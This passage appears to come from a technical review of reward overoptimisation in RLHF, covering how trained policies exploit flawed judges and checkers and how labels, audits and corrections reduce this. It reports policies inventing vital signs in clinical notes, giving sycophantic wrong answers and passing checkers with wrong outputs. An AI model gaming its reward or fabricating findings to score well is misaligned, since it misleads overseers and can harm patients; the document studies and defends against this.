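The two trained models differed in quality by 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). The difference in invented vital signs is less precise (interval 5 to 41 percentage points) because the repeats varied widely. After only 32 updates the groups did not differ, and 0.5% of notes in each had three or more invented vital signs.

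Envelope labels prevented harm here but did not clearly improve quality, which rose by only 0.007 over the untrained model, well within the margin of error. GPT-5.6 Terra labelled the eight notes and also graded the final ones, so any mistakes it makes consistently would not show up in the results.

The rewritten rubrics help explain the difference. Both kinds included an instruction not to reward invented findings, but the penalties differed. In the first repeat, under the rubric based on the reference policy's notes, a false claim was normally supposed to limit an element to one point out of two. A note that left out vital signs got no points for them, so inventing them could still raise the score. The rubric based on envelope notes removed that advantage by giving no points for an invented set of readings.

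Dandapanthula and colleagues also ran an earlier version of the experiment once, with older models and with Claude Opus 4.8 in place of the physicians. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 0.8% to 22.1% after training against the uncorrected judge. It was 17.4% when the labeled outputs came from the reference policy and 0.2% when they came from the envelope.

### Sycophantic answers to trivia questions

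The sycophancy experiment removes most of these uncertainties, because the true answers are known and the researchers calculated the optimised policy exactly. There were only 116 answers to label, two for each of 58 questions. Labelling an answer replaced the judge's score with the true score.

At β = 4, the error rate was 37.7% without labels. Labelling 256 draws from the reference policy left it above 33%, while labelling 256 draws from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%, below the 3.1% before optimisation. The judge overrated only wrong answers, which made up about half of the envelope's draws but 3% of the reference policy's.

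Collecting all 116 labels took an average of 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the reference policy. This difference overstates how many labels the envelope saves on this task, because a repeated answer doesn't need to be checked again. With 58 different answers labelled under each method, the error rate was 36.9% for the reference policy and 19.4% for the envelope. With all 116 labelled, the results were identical. For clinical notes, the number of draws is a better guide to the labelling work, because almost every draw is a new text that a physician would have to read.

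### Labelling the optimised policy's own outputs

Designers could skip the envelope's weights and simply label outputs from the policy optimised against the uncorrected proxy. Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this too. In the clinical experiment, after 64 updates, it did at least as well as the envelope:

| Source of the eight labels | Quality | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Unsupported claims per note |
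|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.589 | 29 of 192 | 6.7 |
| Proxy-optimised policy | 0.680 | 1 of 192 | 3.6 |
| Envelope | 0.666 | 4 of 192 | 4.6 |

The difference in quality between the last two rows could easily be due to chance, but the difference in unsupported claims is statistically clear. The researchers set the rejection sampler to keep about 80% of the optimised policy's notes, so the two methods were bound to be similar. Across the three repeats, 17 of the 24 labelled notes were the same for both methods. The clinical results are therefore good evidence for labelling the kind of output that optimisation produces, but not for giving rare outputs extra weight, as the envelope does.

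That extra weight helped somewhat in the sycophancy experiment, where labelling 256 draws from the optimised policy left an error rate of 4.8%, compared with 2.1% for the envelope. It helped much more in the simulation with four bad outputs, whose proxy scores were 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. At β = 2, a three-point lead multiplies the odds by e^6, or about 400, so the optimised policy almost always produced the highest-scoring one. Labelling its outputs corrected that error but not the other three, and regret stayed above 3.4, compared with about 4.0 without labels. With 64 labels from the envelope, regret fell below 0.2.

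The researchers used the true reward to set M and S in this simulation, an advantage real designers wouldn't have. Designers could also correct the worst error, optimise again and label the new policy's outputs, but that takes several rounds of labelling and training.

### Choosing labels by uncertainty

Active learning is an older and more general way to reduce the number of labels needed. A common version selects the examples the model is least certain about. This suits errors that show up as uncertainty, but it can miss cases where a proxy is confidently wrong.

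In the three-answer example, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the proxy's scores into probabilities that one answer beats another. These correctly favor the good answer over the poor one, at 73%, but wrongly favor the exploit over both the good answer, at 73%, and the poor one, at 88%. If designers label the comparisons closest to 50% first, they will label the comparison between the exploit and the poor answer last, although it is the proxy's worst mistake.

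*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) calls confident errors of this kind unknown unknowns. Its example is an image classifier that labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence because its training images were unrepresentative. Since confidence scores don't reveal such errors, the paper proposes using the labels collected so far to decide where to search next. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an AI judge also needs to identify when to ask for guidance, but language models are unreliable at reporting their own uncertainty.

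A better measure of uncertainty can help. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, distinguished two reasons a reward model may be uncertain about a pair of answers. The answers may be almost equally good, in which case a second opinion adds little, or they may be unlike its training data. Their reward model estimates the second kind of uncertainty from how far the pair is from its training data. Pairs with uncertainty above a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a slower and more accurate judge, and the reward model judges the rest.

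On RM-Bench, a test with answers designed to exploit reward models' preferences for certain styles, the reward model alone was right 68.0% of the time. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% when the same number of pairs were chosen at random. Policies trained with this system benefited less. With about 18% of comparisons sent to DeepSeek-R1, the policy's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark was 29.8%, compared with 28.5% when the pairs were chosen at random and 28.1% with the reward model alone.

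This measure might flag an exploit that looks unfamiliar, even if the reward model scores it confidently. An invented blood-pressure reading would be harder to catch, because it looks just like a real one and can only be identified by comparing it with the transcript.

Choosing the most uncertain cases can also waste labels on near-duplicates. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) found this problem and changed the selection method to also favour varied prompts. The new method needed 33% to 68% fewer labels to learn human preferences on two datasets, but this doesn't show that the resulting reward models would be safe to optimise.

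Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, took nearly the opposite approach to choosing pairs. They first picked the prompts on which the language model's answers varied most. They then labelled the pairs of answers to those prompts whose implied rewards differed most, reasoning that the model would learn most from correcting a confident mistake. In the three-answer example, this method would label the pair containing the exploit and the poor answer first. With GPT-4 as the labeller and models of about a billion parameters, it raised win rates by an average of 1% to 6%.

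*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of selection on newer models with up to seven billion parameters. The selection improved win rates little or not at all compared with choosing pairs at random, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did keep a small model, Gemma-2B, from losing much of its general ability in some runs. Other selection methods, which the paper did not test, might do better.

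They explain the result by noting that the candidates in both conditions came from the current policy, so even a random choice was informative. This fits the clinical experiment, where changing the source of the labelled notes made a large difference and reweighting them made little. If the available answers from the reference policy don't include an exploit, an active learner that can choose only among them will have trouble finding one, whatever selection rule it uses.

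*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) also changes where the outputs come from. For some comparisons, it draws both answers from the current policy. For the rest, it draws one from a version pushed further in the direction that training has already taken, and the other from a version moved back towards the reference policy. The paper derives this mixture so that fitting the labels would move the policy in nearly the same direction as training on the true reward. In one set of experiments, with a reward model supplying the labels in place of people, the method needed over 40% less labelling and computation.

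### Labels on the best outputs

Stronger models are another source of informative outputs. *Chasing the Tail* calculates that a proxy can misgrade most responses and still guide training almost perfectly at moderate KL divergence, provided it ranks the top 10% correctly. The reference policy rarely produces such responses, so the researchers collected them from stronger models. They then had GPT-4.1 compare two excellent responses to the same prompt and add rubric criteria that would distinguish them.

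An eight-billion-parameter model trained with these rubrics had a 21.7% win rate against a stronger model on medical questions when the rubric came from the prompt alone. The win rate rose to 22.4% after one comparison of good responses, 26.5% after one comparison of excellent ones, and 34.4% after four comparisons of varied, excellent ones. Overoptimisation also began later in training. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which model won, but scores on HealthBench, which uses rubrics from physicians, also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351.

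Better accuracy on strong responses explains only part of the gain. The initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on 40.3% of pairs of strong responses, with ties counted as errors. Four comparisons of excellent responses raised agreement to 49.2%. Four comparisons of responses that were both excellent and varied raised it less, to 47.9%, but led to a better policy.

The calculation gives the most weight to outputs with high proxy scores. These include excellent responses, if the proxy is roughly right, but also exploits. Labelling a stronger model's best notes can help a judge tell excellent work from good work. But those notes are much less likely to contain invented vital signs, so labelling only them could leave the judge's most dangerous error uncorrected.

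## Collecting new labels as the policy changes

The envelope distribution is an attempt to anticipate, before the main training run, which outputs optimisation might make common. Designers can instead let the policy change, see what it produces and buy labels for that. Christiano and colleagues worked this way in 2017, when people kept comparing clips while the agents learned. One round of the loop has four steps:

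1. Sample outputs from the current policy.
2. Buy true-reward labels for some of them.
3. Retrain the proxy with the new labels.
4. Optimise the policy against the new proxy, then start again.

### Errors that surface one at a time

Suppose the three-answer example has a second exploit. Exploit A is the old one, with a proxy reward of 2, and exploit B has a proxy reward of 3. Both have a true reward of −1. The reference policy gives each exploit 1% of the time, and the poor and good answers 49% each. The designers buy eight labels per round, which correct the proxy's score for every kind of answer that turns up among them and change nothing else. If each round starts again from the reference policy, with β = 4, the likely course is:

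| Round | Good | Exploit A | Exploit B | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original proxy) | 1.6% | 1.8% | 96.6% | −0.97 |
| 2 (exploit B corrected) | 46.9% | 52.3% | 0.0% | −0.05 |
| 3 (both corrected) | 98.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.98 |

The first eight labels are almost certain to include exploit B but have only a 13% chance of including exploit A. Once the designers have corrected exploit B, the proxy correctly scores 98% of the first policy's answers. Optimising against the corrected proxy then makes exploit A the most common answer. The labels made the proxy reliable on the old policy's answers, but the next round of training moved the policy towards answers that the proxy still scored wrongly.

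Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) saw a similar pattern with learned reward models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. At intervals during each round, they compared the proxy's scores for the policy's answers with a gold reward model's scores, looking at the whole spread as well as the average. The mismatch shrank at first, as the policy's answers became more like those covered by the latest labels. It grew again as training moved the policy beyond those answers, and this growth was fastest in the first round.

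Repeatedly collecting labels and retraining may never converge. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem on predictors that influence the data they later have to predict. Repeated retraining converges if, among other conditions, a small change in the predictor causes only a small change in the data. Policy optimisation tends to violate that condition. At β = 4, lowering one answer's proxy reward by one point divides its odds by about 55, so a modest correction can replace one dominant kind of output with another.

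### Four rounds with a gold model

Wolf and colleagues ran the loop for four rounds. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better one. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxies had 70 or 160 million, all tiny by 2026 standards. The researchers varied how they combined the labels from different rounds, how they combined the reward models, and where each round's policy started.

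Pooling all the labels collected so far worked better than keeping only the newest 1,000 or drawing a constant-size mixture of old and new labels. The two-exploit example suggests one reason to keep old labels. The second policy almost never gives exploit B, so a proxy retrained only on its answers might overrate B again. Pooling takes more compute as the training set grows, but it requires no extra labels because the designers already have the old ones.

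Even the version that kept only the newest labels did much better in round four than in round one. Its reward model learned from 1,000 comparisons both times, so the gain came from labelling a later policy's answers, not from having more labels. The evidence for this version is weaker because it had only four repeats, while the others had eight. The pooled version's last reward model learned from 4,000 comparisons, but Wolf and colleagues did not test 4,000 comparisons of the reference policy's answers. We therefore can't tell how much of pooling's advantage would remain if the designers bought all the labels at the start.

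In round one, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By round four, it stayed positive at KL divergences that large under all three ways of combining the labels, provided each round started from the reference policy. Gains levelled off after about three rounds for most versions, and all versions still overoptimised slightly after four.

When the proxies were small, combining the reward models from different rounds, by averaging their scores or their parameters, did not clearly improve on using the latest one. With the larger proxies, by the fourth round, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the results of pooling labels.

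### Where each round should start

Restarting each round from the reference policy gave the most reliable results. When each round continued from the previous policy, overoptimisation in the second round did lasting damage, and the average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. When labels were combined in the same way but each round started afresh, the score improved every round. Starting each round from a weighted average of earlier parameters also gave steady improvement, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

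The exponential tilt helps explain this. In the two-exploit example, if the second round starts from the first round's policy and the KL penalty measures distance from that policy, exploit A makes up 98% of answers instead of 52%, because the second tilt adds to the first. The third round would still recover with an exact tilt, but real training may not, because it can reinforce only the answers it samples, and Wolf and colleagues found that prolonged optimisation had reduced the variety of the policy's answers.

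*TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a related problem in repeated rounds of DPO. Noisy labels can distort the policy trained in one round. If that policy becomes the reference for the next round, the distortion enters the next round's objective and can grow.

Restarting throws away whatever the last policy learned. If labels confirm that the last policy is good, as in the earlier case of notes with drug warnings, designers have a reason to continue from it.

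### Retraining without new labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to adapt the proxy without collecting new labels. A reward model too simple to match the true reward everywhere will fit best where it has the most data, so even unlimited labels on the reference policy's outputs would leave it inaccurate elsewhere. Their method retrains the reward model with more weight on old comparisons whose answers the current policy is likely to produce. If training has made both answers in a comparison ten times as likely, that comparison gets a weight of 100.

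On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter policy, three rounds of this raised the win rate, as judged by a gold model, from 62.9% to 73.6%. The reweighting may explain only a small part of that gain. Very unequal weights make the retrained model unreliable, so Ackermann and colleagues raised every weight to the power 0.001, which turns even a weight of a million into about 1.01. They also measured each round's KL penalty against the previous policy instead of the original one. In a single run of each version, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Three rounds of the full method reached 71.7%.

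Ackermann and colleagues' policies kept improving even though each round continued from the last, unlike the policies that Wolf and colleagues trained this way. The reason may be the KL penalty, which Ackermann and colleagues weighted at 0.05 and Wolf and colleagues at 0.0001. The larger penalty probably reduced the damage done in the early rounds.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model at every training step. Their reward model takes as input the text of an answer and the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy's network computes while processing that text. These numbers change as the policy changes. To save computation, the researchers retrain only the part that processes the hidden states and the final layer that outputs the score.

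In one setting with an eight-billion-parameter policy, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, from 30.2% to 38.2%, and the reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of labelled comparisons from 72.3% to 78.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate to 26.4%, so the states carried useful information.

However, the new training pairs contain no true-reward labels. For each prompt, Huang and colleagues pair the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest, and treat the higher-scoring one as the winner. In the three-answer example, the exploit would win every pair that included it, so the update would strengthen the proxy's worst error. The method may help a mostly accurate proxy stay accurate as the policy changes, but it wouldn't expose an error that the proxy makes confidently. Similarly, reweighting can't correct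 the score of an exploit that appears in none of the old comparisons.

### Repairing a hand-written proxy

Many designers already have a reward that is mostly right, and they may need fewer labels to correct it than to learn a new one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the hand-written proxy and learns a correction to add to it:

repaired reward = hand-written proxy + correction

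The correction is a neural network that assigns a number to each step an agent takes. Training fits it to people's comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula and adds two penalties. The first keeps the correction close to zero on pairs that the hand-written proxy already ranked correctly. The second keeps it close to zero on the better member of each pair that the proxy ranked wrongly. Both penalties weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows.

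If people prefer the good answer to the exploit, designers can fix the ranking by raising the good answer's reward above 2 or by lowering the exploit's below 1. The comparisons don't determine which to use, but the second penalty favours lowering the exploit's reward, which suits proxies that go wrong by rewarding bad behaviour too much. It also prevents a side effect seen in a version of the tomato-watering grid where the reference policy visited only three of the tomatoes. Without the penalties, the correction raised the reward for those three, and the agent learned to copy the reference policy instead of looking for the rest.

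In each round, the method draws k runs from the policy optimised against the latest repaired reward and k runs from the reference policy. It asks for a preference on every pair made up of one run from each policy, which gives k² comparisons. The researchers used 361 comparisons per round for the tomato grid and the traffic simulation, 1,521 for glucose and 6,241 for COVID restrictions. They pooled the labels and retrained the correction from scratch each time.

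After two rounds (722 comparisons), the repaired reward produced a much better policy in the tomato grid than any alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. The same was true after 3,042 comparisons for glucose and 12,482 for COVID. On traffic, learning from scratch did equally well. In the tomato grid, an agent trained on a reward learned from scratch still failed after 1,800 comparisons. Its reward model had learned that visiting more tomatoes was better, so it rewarded every visit, and the agent stayed with a single tomato.

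These totals may overstate the work, because the 361 comparisons in a round involve only 38 runs. An expert who could score runs consistently would need to watch only those 38. All the labels were simulated from the true reward, and each result is an average over three repeats.

The reference policy can be poor because it serves only as a contrast. The method matched or beat the alternatives even when the reference policy was randomly initialised. But optimising a repaired reward harder is not always safe. In the glucose simulation, training for longer than the researchers did when making the repairs eventually lowered the true reward.

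### What the guarantees cover

The method's regret, meaning its total shortfall in true reward over T rounds, grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on the average shortfall per round therefore shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. The proof assumes that the true reward of a run is a weighted sum of known features and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

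The bound covers a variant that sometimes replaces the usual comparison with one between the two policies whose difference is most uncertain. Finding those policies is impractical in large problems, so the experiments left this step out and the bound doesn't apply to them. The bound also matches, up to constants, the one for an earlier method that learns a reward from scratch, so the evidence that starting from a hand-written proxy saves labels comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

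A second theorem does apply to the simpler version, under stronger assumptions, including error-free labels on every pair of possible runs. If the optimised policy is the same in two successive rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The idea of the proof is that people have already compared the two policies, and the repaired reward matches all their answers. If the reference policy were truly better, the repaired reward would be higher for it, and the optimised policy would not be the best available. The theorem does not guarantee that the policy will stop changing.

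### Searching for the proxy's worst errors

Optimising against a proxy tends to expose the outputs it overrates but makes those it underrates rarer. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose searching for errors of both kinds. Their proxy is a learned simulator, in which an agent trains before it acts in the real environment. They look for the simulator with the smallest worst-case error:

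minimise, over simulators, the largest value over policies of |true value of the policy − its value in the simulator|

The largest gap over all policies is provably at most a constant times the best score in another reinforcement learning problem, where the reward at each step is the size of the simulator's prediction error. Instead of searching over all policies, designers can therefore use an ordinary algorithm to train a policy that seeks out these errors, collect real data where it goes, retrain the simulator and repeat.

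Dann and colleagues tested this on four control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Policies trained entirely in simulators built from error-seeking data came close to the best possible performance in the real task. A standard method, which collected data with a reward-seeking policy, failed on three of the four. The two methods also trained their simulators differently, so the choice of data may not explain the whole difference.

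Dann and colleagues argue that the same approach applies to reward models, but they have not tested it there. A simulator's error is easy to measure if the agent can take a step in the real environment and see what happens. A reward model's error on a clinical note is unknown until a physician grades the note, so designers can't train a policy to seek out errors without collecting those grades. For reward models, Dann and colleagues suggest using the policy that maximises the proxy as the adversary, but this returns the method to the ordinary loop, which misses outputs that the proxy underrates.

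### Several rounds or one

In the two-exploit example, the loop needs 16 labels and three training runs. A well-chosen envelope would give each of the four kinds of answer a probability of about a quarter, so 16 draws would have a 98% chance of including both exploits. The envelope approach would then take one batch of labels and two training runs, including the run against the uncorrected proxy. Designers need to know roughly how large the proxy's errors might be to choose the envelope well, but they don't need to know this to use the loop, because each new policy shows which errors matter next.

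In the clinical experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues, effectively one round of the loop did at least as well as the envelope. Further rounds matter when one error hides others. Their simulation had four overrated outputs and might have needed a separate round for each.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds in about 35 hours on a single graphics processor. A physician spending ten minutes on each of 4,000 labels would need about 670 hours, so at that scale labels would cost far more than computing. With a large model, each additional training run could be expensive too, and every round has to wait for the physician. None of these studies compares several rounds with a single well-chosen batch on the same label budget for a language model.

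Splitting a fixed budget into batches also makes each batch less informative. If an error affects 5% of the current policy's notes, a physician who grades 48 of them in one day has a 91% chance of seeing it, but a batch of 12 gives only a 46% chance. If the proxy still favours that error, further optimisation will probably make it more common and easier to find in the next batch. Finding it then is soon enough for draft notes that no one has used, but an agent's mistake may cause harm before the next batch is graded.

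## Using a few true evaluations to estimate, correct and stop

Designers can also leave the proxy as it is and use a physician's grades directly. With a few grades, they can estimate a policy's true quality, correct its training signal, or detect that training has gone on too long.

### Training with the reward mostly hidden

In 2016, Paul Christiano proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees its true reward on only a small share of episodes but has to do well on all of them. The other episodes are still useful because they show how the environment responds and may contain easily measured signals that predict the reward. Christiano also described using a series of increasingly expensive labels. For clinical notes, an AI judge might score every draft, a nurse one in 100 and a specialist one in 10,000. The nurse's scores would be used to check the AI judge's, and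 the specialist's to check the nurse's. For two million drafts, the specialist would grade 200, which would take about 33 hours at ten minutes each.

Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, credit Christiano with the idea and present the first practical algorithm for neural networks. The reward is available in some settings and missing in others. A self-driving car, for example, might get a reward on closed courses but not on public roads. The agent first learns a good policy in the settings with a reward. It then uses its successful runs there as demonstrations, from which it infers a reward for the other settings while it practises in them. On simulated robot tasks, this worked better than fitting a reward model to the known rewards. However, the agent could collect unlimited experience in the settings with a reward, so the method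 reduces the number of settings where someone must measure the reward, but not necessarily the number of measurements.

### Paying to see the reward

In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the agent chooses an action at every step and decides whether to pay a fixed cost to see the reward. The reward counts towards its total either way. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial in which the two treatments are cheap but having doctors evaluate each extra patient costs £5,000. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments looks tiny, and the researchers must decide whether another evaluation is worth the money.

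Standard exploration methods don't determine when to request a true evaluation. Some agents assume uncertain rewards are high, and others draw a plausible set of rewards at random and act as if it were correct. Both plan as though they knew the rewards, so they have no reason to request a true evaluation and never learn anything.

Valuing one evaluation at a time also fails. Suppose a physician has approved 15 of 20 notes from one policy and 13 of 20 from another. One more grade can't change which policy is ahead, so an agent using a greedy calculation gives it no value and stops grading, even though another 50 grades might well reverse the order. An exact calculation has to consider every sequence of future evaluations and what the agent would do after each. Even for simple choices with yes-or-no rewards, the number of situations grows as n^(2K) for K options and n rounds. With three options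 and 1,000 rounds, that is on the order of 10¹⁸.

Krueger and colleagues use a rule of thumb instead. They estimate how many evaluations it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best, and keep evaluating only while the cost of that many evaluations is below a multiple of the expected loss from committing now. In their tests, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it coped better with different costs. When the agent repeatedly faces the same choice, it should evaluate for a while and then stop for good, because once it stops, its beliefs stay the same and fewer rounds remain in which to use anything it might learn.

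Paying to observe rewards also makes learning slower in the worst case. The total shortfall over n rounds grows as n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) when observing rewards is free. Halving the average shortfall per round therefore takes eight times as many rounds, rather than four times as many.

Whether a reward is worth querying depends on the decisions it could change. In one of Schulze and Evans's examples, the agent passes through a fixed series of states and makes its only choice at the end, so it should query only the rewards at that last step. In another, the choice comes first and every later reward matters. Their tree-search algorithm, which simulates possible futures with and without querying the reward, was close to optimal on small problems, but they found obstacles to scaling it up. A language model has far too many possible outputs for this calculation. The agents in both papers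 also have no proxy, so they learn about the reward only through queries.

### Correcting an average

A proxy can make a small number of labels go further when designers want to estimate a policy's average true reward. They average the proxy over a large number of outputs, then have an expert label a few random ones and add the average gap between true and proxy reward:

corrected average = average proxy reward on N outputs + average of (true − proxy) on n labelled outputs

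This estimator is unbiased however bad the proxy is, because the second term cancels the proxy's error on average. Survey statisticians have long called it the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to other statistics, such as medians and regression coefficients, with predictions from any machine-learning model. When N is very large, the estimator's variance is close to the variance of the gap divided by n, so it is more precise than averaging the labels alone only if the gap varies less than the true reward.

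Correcting a judge's grades with physician grades saves labels only if the gap between the two varies less than the physician grades do. For a judge that passes or fails each note, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the gap's variance as the share of notes on which judge and physician disagree, minus the square of the difference between their pass rates. Suppose they disagree on 10% of notes. If physicians would pass half the notes, their grades have a variance of 0.25 and the gap has a variance of at most 0.10, so the correction saves more than half the labels. If physicians would pass 95%, their grades have a variance of only 0.0475 and the gap has a variance of at least 0.09, so ignoring the judge would be better. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that a corrected judge beats human labels alone only for some combinations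 of judge accuracy and true pass rate.

The remedy in *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) is to multiply the proxy by a coefficient λ in both terms. The estimate remains unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, and λ = 0 means using the labels alone. The variance becomes

[var(true) − 2λ × cov(true, proxy) + λ² × var(proxy)] / n + λ² × var(proxy) / N

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best coefficient:

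λ = cov(true, proxy) / [var(proxy) × (1 + n/N)]

If N is much larger than n, the variance with this coefficient is (1 − ρ²) × var(true)/n, where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. With a correlation of 0.8, 48 labels give about the same variance as 133 labels would without the proxy.

The correlation that matters is the one on the outputs of the policy under evaluation. The table gives the variance per label in the three-answer example, assuming unlimited proxy scores:

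| β | Labels alone | Full correction (λ = 1) | Best λ | With the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.92 | −0.56 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 2.25 | −1.85 | 0.07 |

On the reference policy's answers, the full correction cuts the variance by two thirds. At β = 1.5 it makes the estimate noisier, and the best coefficient λ is almost exactly zero. This is expected because, under an exponential tilt, the two rewards have zero covariance where true reward peaks, which makes the best λ zero. The proxy is therefore least useful for reducing variance at the point where designers would want to stop training.

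At β = 4 the proxy becomes informative again because a higher score now usually indicates an exploit. An estimator can use this information by giving the proxy a negative coefficient, λ. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) keeps λ between 0 and 1, so its estimator could at best ignore the proxy here.

### Learning what the proxy's scores mean

A single coefficient is a crude way to use a proxy. In the three-answer example, a proxy score of 2 always means a true reward of −1, so a designer with one labelled answer of each kind could calculate the true average from proxy scores alone.

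Sonabend-W, Laha and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Off Policy Reinforcement Learning*, use a more flexible correction of this kind to learn treatment strategies from health records. Finding out whether a patient responded to treatment often means reading the whole chart, so only a few patients are labelled with true outcomes. All patients have surrogates, such as diagnostic codes and terms in clinical notes. The researchers first fit a model that predicts the true outcome from the surrogates and the patient's history. They then adjust its predictions to remove average errors, which they estimate by comparing each labelled patient's outcome with the prediction of a model fitted without that patient. They use the adjusted predictions for all patients to estimate which treatment works best at each stage. They prove that, in large samples, this is at least as precise as using the labelled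 patients alone, even if the prediction model is wrong.

The result depends on the labelled patients being a random sample of the same population as the rest. The simpler corrections also depend on random sampling. If designers estimate the gap on the reference policy's answers, where it averages −0.03, and apply it to the policy at β = 4, the corrected average is 1.48, but the true reward averages −0.05. Designers therefore need to label each new policy's own outputs or reweight the existing labels to adjust for the difference between policies.

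Unbiased estimates can also be badly wrong when errors are rare. At β = 1.5, a random sample of 25 answers has a 17% chance of containing no exploit. The proxy would then match every label, so the fitted coefficient would be 1 and the estimated correction zero. The designers would report an average of 0.90 with almost no apparent uncertainty, when the true figure is 0.69. The usual confidence intervals are reliable only if the sample is large enough to include these rare errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues also give intervals that remain valid in small samples, but these are wider.

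### Correcting the training signal

The same idea can correct each training step instead of a final average. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study training against an automatic checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. They first prove that no monitor that sees only the training record can identify the wrong answers the checker accepts. If the checker accepted the same answers, training would proceed identically whether all of them were correct or many were wrong.

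They audit a random share of the accepted answers for true correctness and push the policy away from the errors. If they audit one accepted answer in four, they count each error they find four times, so the correction is right on average. A plain penalty on errors could also make correct answers rarer, because the same network parameters affect both. So they remove any part of the correction that would change how fast the checker's acceptance rate is rising. Since every accepted answer is either correct or an error, whatever share the correction takes from errors then goes to correct answers.

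They tested this on a small language model that had to replace digits according to rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were right. After ordinary training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

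Even auditing a quarter of the notes in a run of two million clinical notes would take about 83,000 hours of a physician's time. Auditing one note in 10,000 would be feasible, but each audited error would then count 10,000 times, and a batch would usually contain either one such error or none. Moya and colleagues warn that small audit rates can make individual corrections too noisy to oppose the errors. Their experiment also started with a model that often made errors, because they had included errors in its earlier training.

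*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) needs fewer labels, because it uses them only to estimate how often the checker wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers. In its simplest form, the corrected reward is

(reward − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate)

If the checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, the corrected reward is about 1.14 for an accepted answer and about −0.29 for a rejected one. This correction improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. But a wrong answer that the checker accepts still gets the same reward as an accepted correct one, so the method corrects for random mistakes without discouraging a policy from exploiting systematic ones.

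Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply the correction to DPO in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. They calculate the training loss on many comparisons labelled by an AI judge. They then use a smaller set with true labels to calculate how much the loss changes when the judge's labels replace the true ones, and subtract that change from the first loss. They use weights to adjust for the two sets of answers coming from different sources.

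In their summarisation test, they made the judge favour long summaries, so that it agreed with the true labels on only 63% of pairs. Another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, supplied the true labels. With true labels on 20% of the data, the correction raised the policy's win rate to 74.6%, from 71.8% for ordinary DPO on the same mixture of labels. DPO with true labels throughout reached 81.6%. With true labels on 5% of the data, or roughly 740 labels, the correction raised the win rate from 67.1% to 69.5% according to Haiku, but a second judge not used in training showed almost no difference, 69.9% against 69.5%. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a similar correction for image generators and reports the largest gains where the synthetic labels are furthest from human preferences.

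Like Ackermann and colleagues' reweighting, these corrections can't reveal an exploit that appears in none of the old comparisons. Xia and colleagues also have an online method that reweights the true labels as the policy changes, but in practice they limit each weight to between 0.8 and 1.25. If training made an exploit 50 times as common, its label would count for only 1.25 times as much as before. Without such limits, a few labels could dominate the correction. In their tests, even a slightly wider range lowered win rates.

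### Deciding when to stop

Deciding when to stop training takes far fewer labels than correcting every step. Designers save copies of the policy (checkpoints) during training and have an expert label a random sample of outputs from each. They stop when true reward clearly falls, and keep the best checkpoint. Training on the proxy often raises true reward before that point. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that, for the first few passes through the data, training on a proxy could raise true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer proxy training, true reward levelled off sooner than with true-reward training and could fall.

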